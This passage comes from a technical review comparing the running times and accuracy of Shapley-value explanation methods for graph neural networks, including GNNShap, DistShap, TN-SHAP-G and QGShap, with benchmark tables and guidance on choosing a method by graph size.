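High2low takes a fifth of the time and loses about 8% of the fidelity, which seems worthwhile for anyone with many molecules to explain. Yuan and colleagues do not explain why Low2high took 107 seconds in this test and 78 in the other. The leaf size may have differed, since pruning to smaller leaves would take longer.

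### Running many calls at once

GNNShap is fast largely because it runs the GNN on batches of up to 1,024 altered graphs at once. The table shows the total time in seconds for 100 explanations, which Akkas measured on an Nvidia Titan RTX GPU.

| Method | Samples per node | Cora | PubMed | Facebook | Coauthor-Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | – | 96 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| GraphSVX | 1,000 | 908 | 1,282 | 3,382 | 4,057 |
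| GraphSVX's sampler in GNNShap's code | 10,000 | 24 | 26 | 100 | 68 |
| GNNShap | 10,000 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 15 | 46 |
| GNNShap | 50,000 | 23 | 16 | 52 | 223 |

The third row shows how much of the speedup comes from the implementation. GraphSVX's sampler ran 34 to 59 times faster inside GNNShap's code, even with ten times as many samples. A slow explainer may therefore have an efficient algorithm that is poorly implemented, and readers can't tell this from published running times.

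When Akkas ran the GNN on one altered graph at a time, the calls for 10,000 samples per node took 519 seconds on Cora. With batching, the whole explanation took 6.7 seconds. The speedup was 104-fold on PubMed but only 12-fold on Coauthor-Physics, where limited GPU memory forced Akkas to cut the batch size to 128. With the calls batched, generating the masks was the slowest step until Akkas moved it to the GPU too. On PubMed, the GNN calls then took 4.0 seconds, the regression 0.9 and the masks 0.1.

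These times imply that GNNShap made roughly 1,400 calls per second on Cora without batching and 106,000 with it, after skipping the 29% of samples that need no call. At the slower rate, SubgraphX's 876,000 calls would take more than ten minutes. The measured time was 78 seconds, which suggests that stored scores and short passes save most of that time. GStarX's 12,800 calls would take about nine seconds at the same rate, so much of its 31 seconds probably goes into building and squaring matrices.

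At the faster rate, running the GNN on every coalition is feasible for small molecules. It would take about 2.5 seconds for 18 atoms, 10 seconds for 20 and five minutes for 25. These figures are only a guide, because a three-layer GNN for molecules could be several times slower or faster than Akkas's two-layer GNN. Once all the coalition values are in a table, one can compute the exact Shapley value of every atom and the exact merged value of any subgraph without running the GNN again. A different way of removing nodes would need a new table.

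### DistShap: more GPUs

In a dense network, even a two-layer GNN can have a very large receptive field. Akkas and colleagues used 600,000 samples to explain nodes with 50,000 to 100,000 edges. With 50,000 edges, the masks alone contain 30 billion zeros and ones, and GNNShap ran out of memory on these nodes.

DistShap spreads the work over many GPUs in three stages:

1. Every GPU receives a copy of the target's receptive field and generates an equal share of the masks. It always keeps a mask together with its complement, so all the GPUs process the same total number of edges.
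2. Each GPU runs the GNN on its own masks without communicating with the others.
3. The GPUs solve the regression together. They use an iterative method, conjugate gradients, which avoids building and inverting a matrix with one row and one column per edge.

The table gives the total time for 50 nodes on Nvidia A100 GPUs. The other methods ran on one GPU.

| Data set | GPUs for DistShap | DistShap (s) | GNNShap (s) | GNNExplainer (s) |
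|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor-CS | 8 | 15.9 | 104.7 | 18.1 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 8 | 28.6 | 179.3 | 18.6 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 128 | 129.3 | out of memory | 61.3 |
| ogbn-products | 128 | 106.5 | out of memory | 79.0 |
| Reddit | 128 | 171.2 | out of memory | 1,092.4 |

DistShap finishes sooner by using more GPUs, but it does not reduce the total computation. On Coauthor-CS, it ran on eight GPUs for 15.9 seconds, or 127 GPU-seconds, somewhat more than GNNShap used on one GPU. Explaining 50 Reddit nodes took about six GPU-hours, or more than seven GPU-minutes per node. Using 16 times as many GPUs (128 instead of 8) made DistShap 11 to 13.5 times faster on the three large networks.

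Every node that Akkas and colleagues explained on Reddit and ogbn-products had at most 100,000 edges in its receptive field, although they write of identifying important edges among millions of candidates. Each network has more than 100 million edges in total, and the largest receptive field on Reddit has 37.8 million. That receptive field would fit in a GPU's memory, but its masks would be hundreds of times larger than those in the experiments.

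They chose 600,000 samples because fidelity stopped improving beyond that point on ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products. With 50,000 edges, that is only 12 samples per unknown score. This may be enough to find the few most important edges, which is what their fidelity test measures, but the other edges' scores could still be noisy.

### TN-SHAP-G: fewer calls through a surrogate

TN-SHAP-G, by Heidari and Rabusseau, reduces the number of calls by fitting a compact model to the coalition values. This compact model is a tensor network, which has one small array per node, joined along the edges of the graph. The array for a node with $d$ neighbours has $2\chi^d$ entries, where the bond dimension $\chi$ limits how much information can pass along each edge. With $\chi = 2$, the tensor network for nitrobenzene has 80 entries, compared with 512 coalition values.

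Once fitted, the surrogate gives Shapley values without further model calls. Suppose every other player is present with probability $t$, independently of the rest, and let $g_i(t)$ be the expected marginal contribution of player $i$. The Shapley value is the average of $g_i$ over all $t$ from 0 to 1. For node 1 of the three-node path, the contributions are 0 when it joins nobody, 0.3 when it joins either node alone and 0.9 when it joins both, so

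$$g_1(t) = 2t(1-t) \times 0.3 + t^2 \times 0.9 = 0.6t + 0.3t^2, \qquad \int_0^1 g_1(t)\,dt = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40$$

as before. For $n$ players, $g_i$ is a polynomial of degree at most $n-1$, so evaluating it at $n$ points determines it completely.

On molecules with at most 20 atoms, the surrogate needed as few as 50 model calls for its scores to reach a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact Shapley values. Sampling methods needed 10 to 100 times as many calls to reach 0.95. For larger graphs, Heidari and Rabusseau prove that the number of calls grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes if no node has many neighbours. A hub with 100 neighbours would need an array with $2\chi^{100}$ entries, so the basic design suits molecules much better than social networks.

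TN-SHAP-G made fewer calls but was slower for a single set of scores, taking 197.8 seconds on 20 molecules from the larger mutagenicity collection, while GraphSHAP-IQ took 11.6. Training the surrogate took up nearly all of TN-SHAP-G's time. If users request scores for the same molecule 50 times, TN-SHAP-G takes 301 seconds in total and GraphSHAP-IQ takes 579. With a smaller training budget on a GPU, training averaged 4.12 seconds and TN-SHAP-G became faster after about five requests.

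The comparison of repeated requests is not very convincing, because GraphSHAP-IQ can also store its Möbius interactions and turn them into new scores with little extra computation. TN-SHAP-G seems more useful where GraphSHAP-IQ is not exact, as with a nonlinear readout, or where each model call is slow. The GNNs in this literature are small, and saving thousands of calls that take less than a millisecond each does not justify minutes of training.

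### QGShap: a quantum proposal

*QGShap* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025) proposes computing Shapley values with a quantum algorithm. Estimating an average to within an error $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples on an ordinary computer, but on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries with a quantum routine called amplitude estimation. For an error of 0.01, that is roughly 100 queries instead of 10,000 samples, ignoring constant factors.

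This speed-up does not reduce the number of model calls in QGShap, which runs an ordinary GNN on every non-empty coalition, zero-filling the absent nodes, before the quantum step begins. It then encodes the results in a quantum circuit. The Shapley formula would give the exact answer from these same results with simple arithmetic, whereas amplitude estimation adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$. To save model calls, a quantum computer would have to evaluate the GNN itself on many coalitions in superposition.

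The experiments used small synthetic graphs. In one data set, the GNN must detect whether an edge joins two rings, and the training graphs have at most 15 nodes. A 15-node graph has 32,767 non-empty coalitions, which a single GPU could process in under a second at GNNShap's rate. The good explanations that Jena and colleagues report are therefore evidence that exact Shapley values work well on small graphs, and the quantum step currently offers no practical advantage.

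### Choosing by graph size and budget

For graphs with up to about 20 nodes, running the model on every coalition in batches is probably the best choice. It takes seconds, leaves no sampling error and lets a user compare several game values from the same table of outputs.

For larger molecules, the best method depends on the GNN. GraphSHAP-IQ suits a GNN with one or two layers and a linear readout, because it gives exact scores with a manageable number of model calls. With a nonlinear readout, a regression on about 10,000 masks of all sizes should give node scores within seconds if the calls run in batches. SubgraphX is worth the extra computation when the user wants one connected piece and can wait a minute or two per molecule. Its scores are noisy, so it is sensible to run it again with a new random seed if time allows.

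At the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured, explaining all 2,039 BBBP molecules on one V100 would take SubgraphX 43 hours, GStarX 18 hours, GraphSVX less than two hours, and PGExplainer about 13 minutes including training. EiG-Search also needs little computation because it ranks edges instead of searching a tree. It makes only about three model calls per edge, or just under 80 for a molecule with 26 bonds.

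In citation and social networks, GNNShap can explain nodes with up to several thousand edges on one GPU. Akkas explained 100 Reddit nodes with an average of 7,238 edges in 178 seconds, using 10,000 samples each, while GraphSVX did not finish in five hours. Akkas had reduced the nodes' receptive fields by keeping at most 200 neighbours in the first step and 50 in the second. Sampling neighbours takes much less computation than running DistShap on a supercomputer, but the scores then explain the GNN's prediction for the reduced neighbourhood, which may differ from its prediction for the full one.
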